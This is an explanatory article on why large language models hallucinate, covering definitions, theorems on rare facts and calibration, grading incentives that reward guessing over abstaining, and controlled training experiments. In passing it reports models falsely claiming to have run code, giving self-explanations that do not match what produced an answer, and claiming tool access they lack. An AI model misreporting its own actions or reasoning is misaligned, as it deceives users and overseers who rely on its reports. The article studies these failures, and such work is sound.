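# Hallucination in large language models: invented facts, memories and explanations

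## What it means for a model to invent a fact, a memory or an explanation

In artificial intelligence, a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model makes without signalling doubt. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and their false statements tend to have the same tone and precision as their true ones. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of their colleague Adam Tauman Kalai and got three different dates, all wrong. When they asked for the title of his doctoral dissertation, they got three titles, also all wrong.

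Invented facts like these are the best-known case. Models also produce false memories, such as claiming to have run a program that never ran, and false explanations, such as giving a reason for an answer when that reason played no part in producing it. Understanding what the three have in common requires a rough picture of how a language model works and where its information is stored.

### How a language model works

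In mathematical terms, a language model is a probability distribution over texts. It assigns each possible text a number between zero and one, and all the numbers together add up to one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write the probability of a text of n words as a product:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

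Each factor is the probability of the next word given all the words before it. (Real systems work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) To write, the system picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and computes the probabilities for the next one. "She was born on 3 May" and "She was born on 4 May" are simply two texts, each with its own probability.

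The probabilities come from training. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, an algorithm has the model predict each next token in an enormous body of text. It then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to give the token that actually came next a higher probability. The error on each prediction, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of one in two gives a loss of about 0.7, and one in a thousand gives about 6.9. Nobody labels the training text as true or false. As OpenAI points out, the model gets only examples of fluent language. Any facts it can later recite are a by-product of getting better at prediction.

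Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into one that answers questions. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) describes the usual sequence of post-training stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers, then train it towards answers that people prefer, often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a scoring system rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Liu and Qian (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, survey a form of reinforcement learning in which the reward comes from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests.

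Developers normally freeze a model's weights after training, so its answers can then draw only on the weights and the context window. What the model can draw from the weights alone is its parametric knowledge. The context window is the text the model can process while it writes, including the user's messages and its own earlier replies. Anthropic's tutorial *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the limit for its flagship Claude models as a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. Web search and retrieval (fetching documents for the model before it answers) work by putting text into this window. Chatbot "memory" features do too, with the application saving a note from one conversation and inserting it at the start of a later one.

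Information can also be lost from the context window. When a conversation nears the window's limit, the application may ask the model for a summary and continue from that, without the details the summary left out. Anthropic's *Context windows*, documentation written for the Claude 4 generation, explains that the interface removed the reasoning a model wrote before an earlier reply once the user took a new turn. If the user then asked "why did you say that?", the model had to answer without access to that reasoning.

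*Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory systems, lists kinds of storage besides the weights and the context, such as caches of intermediate results. The model computes those results from the weights and the context, so they add no third source. The weights are usually frozen, but *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment in which an open model with 27 billion parameters received its own weights and its graded answers, edited the weights, and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. What the model gained was stored in the weights, so this case adds no third source either.

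Calibration is how closely the probabilities a model assigns match how often the corresponding statements are true or occur. Kalai and colleagues use an example from the statistician Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she announced a 30% chance, on about 80% of the days for which she announced 80%, and so on. Calibration does not require much knowledge. Someone who gives each of the 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday is perfectly calibrated, but if she has to name one date, she will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

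She could also decline to name one. This is abstention, the second term, which means answering "I don't know" or the equivalent. Because a model can be right, be wrong or abstain on a factual question, its share of right answers is a poor guide to its share of wrong ones. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was right on 24%, abstained on 1% and was wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks slightly lower by accuracy, at 22%, but it abstained on 52% and was wrong on only 26%.

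### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers disagree about what counts as hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) want to reserve the term for confident errors, because these lack the warning that readers get from an answer that opens with "I'm not sure, but". They call a response confident whenever it does not explicitly express uncertainty, regardless of the probabilities inside the model. A model that abstains has therefore not hallucinated, even if the answer was easy to find.

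More researchers support this distinction than apply it. Kim and colleagues reviewed the papers on text with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they also surveyed, all but one said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said that their own work had done so. Readers therefore need to check which errors a published "hallucination rate" counts.

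Other definitions compare a model's output with a source. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the term to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers working on summarization adopted the term and distinguished "intrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the document, from "extrinsic" ones, which add claims that readers cannot confirm from the document but that may well be true. Later researchers began to check statements against facts about the world, and some now check them against the model's pretraining data.

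The same sentence can count as a hallucination under one of these definitions and not under another. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. Someone asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summaries could call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general knowledge questions could call it correct. Liu and colleagues propose that every test specify a reference world that determines what is true, the part of that world available to the model, and a rule for which source to follow when sources conflict. An output then counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false in the reference world.

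A model that guesses a date about a person it has no information on will sometimes be right, and a test will score the answer as correct although nothing supported it. The definition includes the word "unsupported" to cover such lucky guesses, but most measurements can count only the unsupported answers that are false.

People also disagree about the word itself. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology prefers "confabulation" in its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) and treats "hallucination" and "fabrication" as colloquial. Some people who commented on that document objected that the colloquial words attribute human characteristics to machines. The same objection seems to apply to "confabulation", a clinical term for when patients fill gaps in memory with false stories without intending to deceive. Kim and colleagues keep "hallucination" as the general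 term and use "confabulation" only for errors that persist however the question is rephrased. "Hallucination" remains in common use, and it is adequate as long as readers don't take it as a theory of machine perception.

### Facts, memories and explanations

Reference worlds help to sort the statements that models invent. For a claim about a stranger's birthday, the reference world is the outside world, where a register of births might settle the question. For "I ran this code earlier", it is the history of the session. For "I chose B because of the second paragraph", it is the computation that produced the answer B.

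A birthday is an arbitrary fact, meaning that no pattern predicts it, so knowing it requires having encountered it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala call facts arbitrary when the training data do not determine whether they are true. OpenAI compares the problem to image recognition. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs if it is given millions of photographs labeled "cat" or "dog". If the same photographs are labeled with each pet's birthday, the algorithm will keep making errors however good it is, because nothing in a picture of a cat indicates when the cat was born.

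Many arbitrary facts also belong to the long tail, the very large number of facts that appear only once or twice in the training text, perhaps in an obituary or the minutes of a town meeting. Models have trouble when a fact is both arbitrary and rare, but a fact can be one without the other. Einstein's birthday is arbitrary, but so many texts mention it that models seldom get it wrong. The product of two particular seven-digit numbers may appear in no text at all, but it can be calculated.

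"I ran this code earlier" is a memory claim, a statement about what the model saw, did or was told. It is true only if a particular event happened. The weights cannot contain that event, because training ended before the session began, so a record of it has to be in the context. If the context holds the command and its output, the model can base its claim on them. If it holds neither, the model may still produce the sentence, because people who discuss code often write sentences like it. Saved notes help only if they record enough about what happened. Han and colleagues borrow from psychology the distinction between memory of events and memory of facts, and they blame many failures of memory systems on not separating the two. If a note reads "the tests pass", with no date or source, a model could easily present it a week later as the memory of a test that nobody has run since.

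When a model says "I chose B because of the second paragraph", it is giving a self-explanation. The explanation is true, roughly, if the model would not have answered B had that paragraph been absent or different. A claim like this, about what would have happened if something had been otherwise, is called a counterfactual. Even the complete context can't settle whether it is true, because the text contains the paragraph and the answer but doesn't show that one led to the other. Researchers call a self-explanation faithful when it names what really produced the answer. NIST observes that models sometimes lay out the steps by which they supposedly reached a wrong answer, and warns that invented logic or citations can lead people to trust an answer more than they should.

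Whether an explanation of an event in the world is true also depends on what caused the event. "The pipe burst because of the frost" is true if the frost burst the pipe, regardless of how often frost and burst pipes appear in the same sentence.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) classify misleading output in a similar way in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. They distinguish claims about the world, claims about the model's own reasoning, and claims about its abilities, such as falsely claiming to have access to a tool. They call all of these "deception", but their definition does not require intention, and they treat ordinary hallucination as a side effect of training. Of the 50 existing benchmarks they counted, 42% test claims about the world and few test what models claim about their own abilities, which suggests that evidence will be most plentiful for claims about the world.

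### What "not statistical in nature" means

Statements of fact, memory claims and explanations can be grouped together because their truth does not depend on how often similar sentences occur. Correct spelling, by contrast, does depend on usage. The plural of "child" is "children" because people write it that way, so a model that has captured how people write has also captured the correct plural. A stated birthday is correct only if the person was born on that date, even if a thousand web pages give a different one. Similarly, a memory claim is true only if the past event happened, and an explanation is true only if the causal relation it describes exists.

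A learning theorist will object, with good reason, that acquiring such facts is a statistical problem like any other. Kalai and colleagues treat arbitrary facts as an ordinary source of error in learning from a finite sample. They derive a minimum hallucination rate for pretrained models from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. How often a fact appears plainly affects whether a model gets it right, as Einstein's often-repeated birthday shows.

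This account of how a model learns a statement is compatible with the phrase, which is about what makes the statement true. The simplified setting in which Kalai and colleagues prove their result assumes that the correct answer to each question is drawn at random, independently of all the other answers, so no pattern reveals it. Frequency affects whether and how often the model is exposed to the answer, but it does not make the answer correct.

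The objection also applies less to memories and explanations than to birthdays. A stranger's birthday may be in the training text, and more text might supply it, but text collected last year cannot contain a record of what happened in a session this morning or of which paragraph swayed an answer the model has just produced. Training could still instil a more general tendency, such as reporting an action only when the context records it. How reliably a given model does that is again a statistical question that only measurement can answer.

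## Proofs that a model fitted to text will invent rare facts

Theorists have proved lower limits on how often a model will invent arbitrary facts, even if its training text contains no errors and it fits that text well. The proofs rest on a link, first noticed by Alan Turing, between things seen exactly once and things never seen.

### Turing's estimate of what is missing

Suppose a naturalist has caught 1,000 butterflies, and 120 of them are the only specimens of their species in her collection. Turing's estimate of the chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species she hasn't caught yet is 120 out of 1,000, or 12%.

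We can see why this works by removing each butterfly in turn and checking whether its species appears among the other 999. It will be missing only if the butterfly was a singleton, so 120 of the 1,000 will be new relative to the rest. The naturalist doesn't need to know how many species exist or how common each one is.

The missing mass is statisticians' term for the probability that the next observation will be something new. Kalai and colleagues rely on a guarantee that, for any distribution, Turing's estimate from N independent observations is within about 6/√N of the true missing mass at least 99% of the time. This allows an error of 19 percentage points for 1,000 butterflies, but only 0.6 points for a million observations.

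The same reasoning applies to text. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large body of text are singletons, about a fifth of further birthday statements from the same sources will give birthdays that the text doesn't contain.

### How calibration turns missing facts into invented ones

Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to put a lower limit on how often a model hallucinates. In their simplified setting, a model learns from documents sampled independently from one source. Each document contains at most one "factoid", a plausible piece of information that could be true or false, such as the claim that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. The documents contain only true factoids, and the trained model writes without a prompt.

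The proof depends mostly on two more assumptions. The first is that false factoids vastly outnumber true ones. For example, there are far more things Alexa Wilkins didn't eat for lunch last Tuesday than things she did. The second is that, once the training documents are fixed, every factoid missing from them is equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala call this condition regularity, and it expresses mathematically what it means for facts to be arbitrary.

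A calibrated model gives unseen factoids, taken together, about as much probability as they have in the source, which is the missing mass. But nothing in the training documents indicates which of the unseen factoids are true. Since nearly all of them are false, nearly all of that probability lands on falsehoods. With at least 99% probability,

hallucination rate ≥ singleton share − miscalibration − 300 × (true factoids ÷ false factoids) − 7/√n

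where n is the number of training documents. The last two terms are tiny when n is large and falsehoods are plentiful enough.

Calibration here applies to whole pieces of information, because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Calibration also makes a model good at prediction. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" or "salad" after "tuna" predicts well, but if the same system writes complete sentences about who ate what and where, almost all of them will be false.

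The limit differs from one kind of fact to another. If half of all posts about people's lunches appear only once, a calibrated model should invent about half of the lunches it describes. Few book and article titles appear only once, because they are repeated in catalogues, CVs and other people's reference lists, so the theorem gives no reason for a model to invent them. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations when Kalai and Vempala were writing, and the two researchers suggested that limited storage capacity might be the cause.

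Nobody can raise this lower limit by much, because Kalai and Vempala also describe a calibrated model that hallucinates no more often than the singleton share. That model repeats stored facts, otherwise picks unseen factoids at random, and would be useless in practice. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that their setup is artificial. For example, real documents contain many facts at once, which they say might make the true minimum lower. The biggest gap is that nobody asks the model questions and it has no way to say "I don't know".

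### Writing true statements is harder than recognizing them

Kalai and colleagues filled that gap with a more general proof. It connects writing with the easier task of deciding whether a statement is valid.

Every plausible statement belongs either to a set V of valid statements or to a set E of errors, with sizes |V| and |E|. The training text is free of errors, so its distribution p gives all its probability to V. The model's distribution is p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability that p̂ gives to E.

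Now set up a test, the "is-it-valid" problem. Half of the test items are valid statements, which appear as often as they do in the training distribution, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can take this test: it accepts a statement if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The threshold 1/|E| is the probability that each error would get if a model spread everything evenly over the errors. Write err_iiv for the share of items that the model gets wrong. Then

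err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ is a measure of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold and the total that the training distribution gives to those same statements.

The proof deals separately with the two ways of failing the test. Each false statement the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|. So each of these mistakes adds at least twice as much to the error rate in writing as to the error rate in the test.

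Suppose instead that the model rejects true statements with a total probability of b in the training text. They make up b/2 of the test. The model must also give statements below the threshold a total probability of b, to within δ. The true statements among them get at most |V|/|E| of this, since there are at most |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|. So errors get at least b − |V|/|E| − δ. Adding the two cases gives the theorem.

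In a small example, the bound is close to the actual error rate. A town has 1,000 people whose birthdays come up equally often, so there are 1,000 true birthday statements and 364,000 false ones. The training text contains 600 of the birthdays but not the other 400. A calibrated model gives each known birthday its correct probability of 1/1,000 and spreads the remaining 40% evenly over the 146,000 statements about the other 400 people, which gives each one 1/365,000. That is just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so the model rejects them all, including the 400 true ones, which make up 20% of the test. Doubling that 20% and subtracting 0.3% for |V|/|E| gives a minimum error rate of 39.7%. The actual rate is 39.9%, because the model guesses 40% of the time and one in 365 guesses is right by luck.

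A model that only repeated the 600 known birthdays would make no errors. But it would give those birthdays a total probability of 100%, whereas they account for only 60% of what people in the town say about birthdays. So δ would be 40%, and the theorem would no longer rule out an error rate of zero.

Pretraining discourages this escape. Because the loss is logarithmic, a model that gives a birthday zero probability has infinite loss if that birthday appears. Kalai and colleagues also give a more general argument, in which they multiply the probabilities of all statements above the threshold by some factor, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to one. When the factor is one, the slope of the loss with respect to it has magnitude δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in the factor would lower the loss, so training hasn't yet reached a minimum.

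This assumes a model flexible enough to make such an adjustment, as large neural networks presumably are. As evidence, OpenAI researchers cite measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. These measurements support the assumption only indirectly, because choosing among four answers is very different from producing a date without being given any options.

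### The limit for birthdays

To get a number for rare facts, Kalai and colleagues add questions and abstention. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from its own list. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes "I don't know", and both count as valid. The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions that the text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. Whatever the training method, with at least 99% probability

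err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the number of wrong answers to question c, and the formula uses the question that has the fewest.

A trained model cannot depend on answers that never appeared in its training text, so the proof can treat those missing answers as if they were drawn at random after training. The draw is independent of how the model sorts possible answers into valid and invalid, so on these questions the model does no better than chance in the is-it-valid test. Its error rate in the test is therefore at least about half the missing mass. The theorem doubles this lower bound, and Turing's estimate lets us substitute sr for the missing mass.

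The 2 in one of the small terms is the number of valid responses to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The other small term, with the logarithm, allows for the chance that the text contains unusually many singletons or that the model guesses unusually well.

A birthday question has 364 wrong answers, so 2/min|E_c| is about 0.5%. This example assumes that 20% of the training examples are singletons.

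| Training examples (N) | Allowance for luck | Lower limit on errors, before subtracting δ | Errors of the best calibrated model constructed so far, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32.9% | none | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 11.8% | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 1.5% | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 0.2% | 19.3% | 20.0% |

With fewer than about 330,000 examples, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative. The popular summary of the theorem, that 20% singletons means at least 20% hallucinations, omits the corrections, which is reasonable only when N is very large and δ is very small. The last column comes from a model that Kalai and colleagues construct to show that the lower bound can't be raised much. They note that experiments on trained models largely support the relationship.

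These percentages are shares of all responses, assuming users ask about people as often as the training text mentions them. The error rate should be lower for someone who asks only about celebrities and higher for someone researching family history.

Putting "I don't know" into the training text doesn't solve the problem, because people write it about things that they themselves don't know. A calibrated model reproduces how often writers decline to answer a given question, and that rate doesn't depend on which answers are missing from the model's training text. The model in the last column abstains exactly as often as the writers do. When it lacks the answer and doesn't abstain, it guesses at random.

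The general theorem also covers errors unrelated to rarity. Until the 1990s many language models were trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Such a model has to continue "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" in the same way, since it can use only the words "out of". If the only choices are "her mind" and "his mind", and the two openings are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. A better model would fix this error, but fixing an error about a birthday missing from the training text requires supplying the birthday.

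### Why giving up calibration is not enough

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that the model that recited 600 birthdays avoided errors because it put no probability on statements missing from its training text, not because of its bad calibration. They call any probability on such statements "innovation".

If the training text contains only truths, every false statement is unseen, so a model that hallucinates also produces unseen statements. The converse is that a model that produces unseen statements very probably hallucinates. This needs Kalai and Vempala's assumptions that truths are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, but it doesn't need calibration. Suppose at most 1,000 of a million unseen statements are true. If a model puts any probability on the unseen statements, there is at least a 99.9% chance that some of it falls on a falsehood.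 With 95% confidence, at least 98% of that probability falls on falsehoods.

The result holds however the model distributes probability over unseen statements. If it spreads the probability thinly, there are too few true statements to receive more than a small share of it. If it concentrates the probability on a few statements, those are almost certainly false. The result also doesn't depend on the size of the training text, so more text helps only to the extent that it leaves the model fewer unseen statements to produce.

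Most language models give every possible text at least a minute probability, so it is unsurprising that they all "innovate" and hallucinate in this sense. Kalai and Vempala had already remarked that what matters is how often they do so. Das and Srivastava's results about rates are more informative, and in their small tests with simple word-sequence models, the rate of innovation closely tracked the rate of hallucination.

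A more serious limitation is that none of this involves the meaning of a statement. In Das and Srivastava's framework, a statement is true if the source of the training text could have produced it. In their example, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia. By this definition, a correct sum that no article contains would count as a hallucination.

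The proofs also leave out reasoning, because they assume that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Suppose the training text gives Ben's birthday and mentions that Ana is his twin. A reader can work out Ana's birthday, but the assumption rules out such inferences. The proofs therefore apply to facts that nothing in the text bears on, and they become weaker as more of the unseen facts follow from seen ones. Das and Srivastava suggest that feedback on what a model's statements mean could reduce its hallucinations while still letting it produce new statements.

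### Why later training can preserve the guessing

A model that doesn't just recite its training text can still avoid inventing facts by saying "I don't know", and post-training could teach it to do so wherever it lacks the answer. But post-trained models still guess. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, and all three were wrong. One gave the name of an investment fund, and the others answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Kalai and colleagues blame this guessing on the way the field grades its models.

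Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best guess has probability q of being right, guessing scores q points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever q is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where q is 1/365.

If abstaining earns t points instead, guessing scores better on average only when q is greater than t. A test can create the same incentive by deducting L points for each wrong answer and giving zero for an abstention. A guess then earns q − (1 − q)L on average, which is positive only when q is greater than L/(1 + L). With a penalty of one point, guessing is worthwhile only above 50% confidence. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of three points and 90% with a penalty of nine.

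Penalizing errors can change which model scores higher on SimpleQA. When Kalai and colleagues reran the comparison of o4-mini with a more cautious GPT-5 model, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, and GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong. Deducting even a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead, with 13.9 points per hundred questions against 12.9. With a full-point penalty, GPT-5-mini would score about −5 and o4-mini about −56, both below the zero that a model would get by always abstaining.

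GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini because it abstained, not because it had learned fewer facts. When both models were told to always give their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, an unhelpful "I don't know" might get a 3 or a 4, while a fair answer containing hallucinations could get a 5 or a 6.

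The arithmetic behind the incentive to guess is beyond dispute, but the incentive's effect on the weights of real models is harder to determine. Test scores can usually influence a model even if developers do not train on the tests, because developers use the scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model. The derivation cannot measure that influence, and GPT-5-mini shows that a developer can release a model that abstains on most questions and accept the lower score. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question, and they tested this on four models.

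### Is hallucination inevitable?

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) claim much more than a lower limit on hallucination in pretrained models. They conclude in *Hallucination is Inevitable* that no design or training can eliminate hallucination from a language model.

Their proof uses the diagonal argument, which the mathematician Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It sets up a table with a row for every model in a list, at every stage of its training, and a column for every possible question. Each cell contains that model's answer to that question. The proof then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on down the diagonal. Every model in the table is therefore wrong about at least one question. If the correct answer to each question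 must also differ from the answers of all the models in earlier rows, every model is wrong about infinitely many questions.

The proof is valid, but its "truth" is a function built to contradict the models, and real facts such as birthdays don't arise that way. The definition of hallucination is also very broad, covering any output other than the single correct one, which would usually include "I don't know". Xu and colleagues concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their main theorem doesn't apply to a model that can consult outside knowledge, such as a database or a search engine.

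*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) replies to the diagonal argument that, given enough good data and a suitable training algorithm, the questions a model gets wrong can have a negligible total probability, even if there are infinitely many of them. For example, a model that failed only on questions more than a million words long would fail on infinitely many questions, but its users would never encounter those failures.

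OpenAI researchers give a simple counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. They describe a system with a database of questions and answers and a calculator. It gives the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would never hallucinate and would be easy to build. They conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for "base models", which have been pretrained but not trained further.

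*Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses computability theory to show a limit of abstention. If a program must always respond to a mathematical sentence with "yes", "no" or an abstention, and is never wrong, it must abstain even on some sentences that the axioms of arithmetic prove or refute. If it said "yes" to every provable sentence and "no" to every refutable one, and abstained only on the rest, its answers would provide a mechanical way of separating the provable sentences from the refutable ones. Logicians have known since the 1950s that no such method exists.

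Imamura's theorem covers only the worst case and gives no error rates. It also doesn't apply to simpler domains, such as arithmetic with addition alone, where an algorithm can settle every question. A finite table could hold everyone's birthday, so the obstacle there is missing information rather than computability.

Researchers have also studied how much variety a system must give up to avoid errors. The system sees examples from an unknown language and has to produce new strings that belong to it. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) measures this variety, or breadth, as the density of the part of the language that the system covers. For any error rate above zero and any breadth up to one half, the paper constructs a collection of languages for which a system can achieve both, but no system can achieve greater breadth even by making more errors, or a lower error rate even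 by covering less. The result doesn't establish that English, or the set of true statements in English, behaves like one of these collections.

So hallucination is not inevitable if a model may abstain. But the model must still choose between answering fewer questions and getting more of them wrong, and for arbitrary facts the missing mass determines how severe that tradeoff is.

### Facts that the model has seen, and facts that no text contains

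The theorems about singletons don't explain invented references, because a well-known title appears in the training text many times. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on limited memory. They assume that the model has seen every fact, that the training text is perfect, and that everything else counts as false. Under these assumptions, an ideal model with enough memory would make no errors. They ask what the best model does when it has too little memory.

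If the facts are a tiny fraction of all plausible statements and the loss is the usual logarithmic one, a model with limited memory does best by giving high confidence to every fact, the same high confidence to some falsehoods, and zero confidence to the rest. The Bloom filter, a data structure computer scientists have long used, behaves the same way. It stores a set very compactly but sometimes reports that an item is in the set when it isn't.

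The memory needed per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the confidence scores for facts and those for falsehoods. For a model that accepts every fact and a share ε of the falsehoods, this is log₂(1/ε) bits. Accepting 1% of falsehoods takes about 6.6 bits per fact, and accepting 0.1% takes about 10. Each halving of the share accepted takes one more bit per fact. Plausible falsehoods are so numerous that accepting even a small share of them means accepting many.

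This would explain why a model trained on thousands of real titles can still accept an invented one as real. Whether it is the reason depends on how much of a model's memory is used for such facts. Guo and Li argue that this may be far less than the model's billions of weights suggest, because learning grammar and general patterns reduces the loss more and needs the same memory. Their theorem is also about judging statements rather than writing them, so applying it to a model that writes a reference list requires a further step.

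Guo and Li point out that retrieval relieves the shortage of memory. It also supplies facts that the training text lacked. Das and Srivastava suggest treating the documents a system can retrieve as an addition to its training text. Their result then applies to anything the system writes that appears in neither the training text nor those documents. OpenAI researchers note that a test that gives no credit for abstaining still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

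These proofs mostly don't cover memory claims. "Did you run the tests?" has only one wrong answer, so the term 2/min|E_c| in the birthday formula equals 2 and the formula gives no lower limit. Kalai and Vempala also see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a text in its context, which would include a record of the session. The proofs apply even less to self-explanations, because they all treat a fact as an item on a list of possible statements or answers, and none of them represents one thing causing another.

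## Experiments that control what a model has read

Applying the theorems about singletons requires counting how often each fact appears in the training text. Outsiders usually can't do this for a commercial chatbot because its developer keeps the text private. Some researchers therefore train models on text they have written themselves, often about invented people, so they know exactly what each model could have learned. They can also train two models on texts that differ in only one respect and attribute any gap between the results to that difference.

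### Varying the share of facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship that Kalai and Vempala proved between singletons, calibration and hallucination. They began with bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. The facts were records from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year.

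The researchers copied each record a random number of times and drew 10,000 training records from the enlarged set. The number of copies followed a Pareto distribution, in which most records have few copies and a few have very many. By changing one parameter of this distribution, the researchers could vary the singleton share from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. Each trained model then generated 10,000 records. A record that named Christopher Nolan as the director of *Dune: Part Two* would count as a hallucination because it isn't on the list of true records.

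As the singleton share went from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose in a roughly straight line from about 0% to about 50%. The theorem permits a rate below the singleton share when a model is miscalibrated, and miscalibration rose too. At the top of the range, the formula allows about 7 points for luck with 10,000 examples, so miscalibration must have been at least 43 points. Miao and Kearns didn't check whether the formula held for each model. They found that the size of each effect varied with the type of model and data, and treated the formula as a guide to the direction of each effect. Bigram models, like trigram models, make some errors unrelated to rarity, such as giving one thriller the date of another.

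To measure miscalibration, the researchers sorted statements into bands by the probability the model assigned them, then compared the model's probabilities in each band with the true ones. This requires knowing the true distribution. When it is unknown, they proved a version of the limit that replaces miscalibration with √(D/2), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the bands' shares of the training examples and the probabilities the model assigns to those bands. If D is 0.08, for example, the limit is 20 percentage points below the singleton share.

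Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models, two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2, on biographies of invented people, with singleton shares from 15.5% to 99.8%. They measured the hallucination rate in biographies that the models wrote freely and "inaccuracy" in completions of prompts such as "[Name]'s birthday is". Models trained on fewer singletons learned faster and scored lower on both measures.

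### Lowering hallucination by upsetting calibration

Miao and Kearns then tried to reduce hallucination by deliberately miscalibrating the model. They trained T5-Small normally for two-thirds of the run, on text with 27.65% singletons, then repeated a random 5% of the examples ten times each. Miscalibration rose and stayed high, and the hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Inaccuracy stayed roughly level, whereas without the repetition it would have kept falling slowly.

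The researchers used bigram models to check the cause. Repeating about 6% of the examples halved hallucination in some cases, but repeating every example had no benefit, because doubling all the counts leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This is likely because repetition concentrates probability on facts the model has already learned well. Like the model that recited 600 birthdays, it makes fewer errors by saying less about everyone else. Inaccuracy is the more relevant measure for a user who asks about a particular person, and the repetition didn't reduce it. Miao and Kearns warn that a model may become prone to bringing up the repeated facts. They compare this to "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude that kept mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge after Anthropic amplified one of its internal features.

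The 40% figure also comes from T5, which has separate parts for reading and writing. Only early repetition reduced hallucination in the two GPT-2 models, and the reduction was 8–10%. Late repetition increased it. GPT-2 is closer in design to today's chatbots, so its smaller reduction is probably a better guide to how repetition would affect them. The theorem gives only a minimum, so it can't be used to predict such differences. Still, the experiments are a reason to question the common practice of removing all duplicates from training text.

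### How many readings a fact needs

A model rarely learns a fact from reading it once. Lu and Zhang (*What the Loss Curve Misses*, 2026) scattered biographies of 20,000 invented people through a large sample of web text. They divided the people into nine equal groups, whose biographies appeared once, twice, four times and so on up to 256 times. Their small models rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, and most of the improvement came between about 10 and 100 appearances. The singleton share can therefore greatly understate how many facts in the training text a model hasn't learned.

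Loss, the usual measure of training progress, can hide differences in recall. Lu and Zhang compared standard 16-bit arithmetic with a 4-bit format that uses fewer computing resources. In the web-text experiment, the 4-bit models needed about 1.5 times as many appearances in the training data to reach the same recall, although their loss on ordinary web text was only about 2% higher. Rounding during the test caused some of that gap, but the 4-bit models still needed 1.3 times as many appearances when tested with 16-bit arithmetic.

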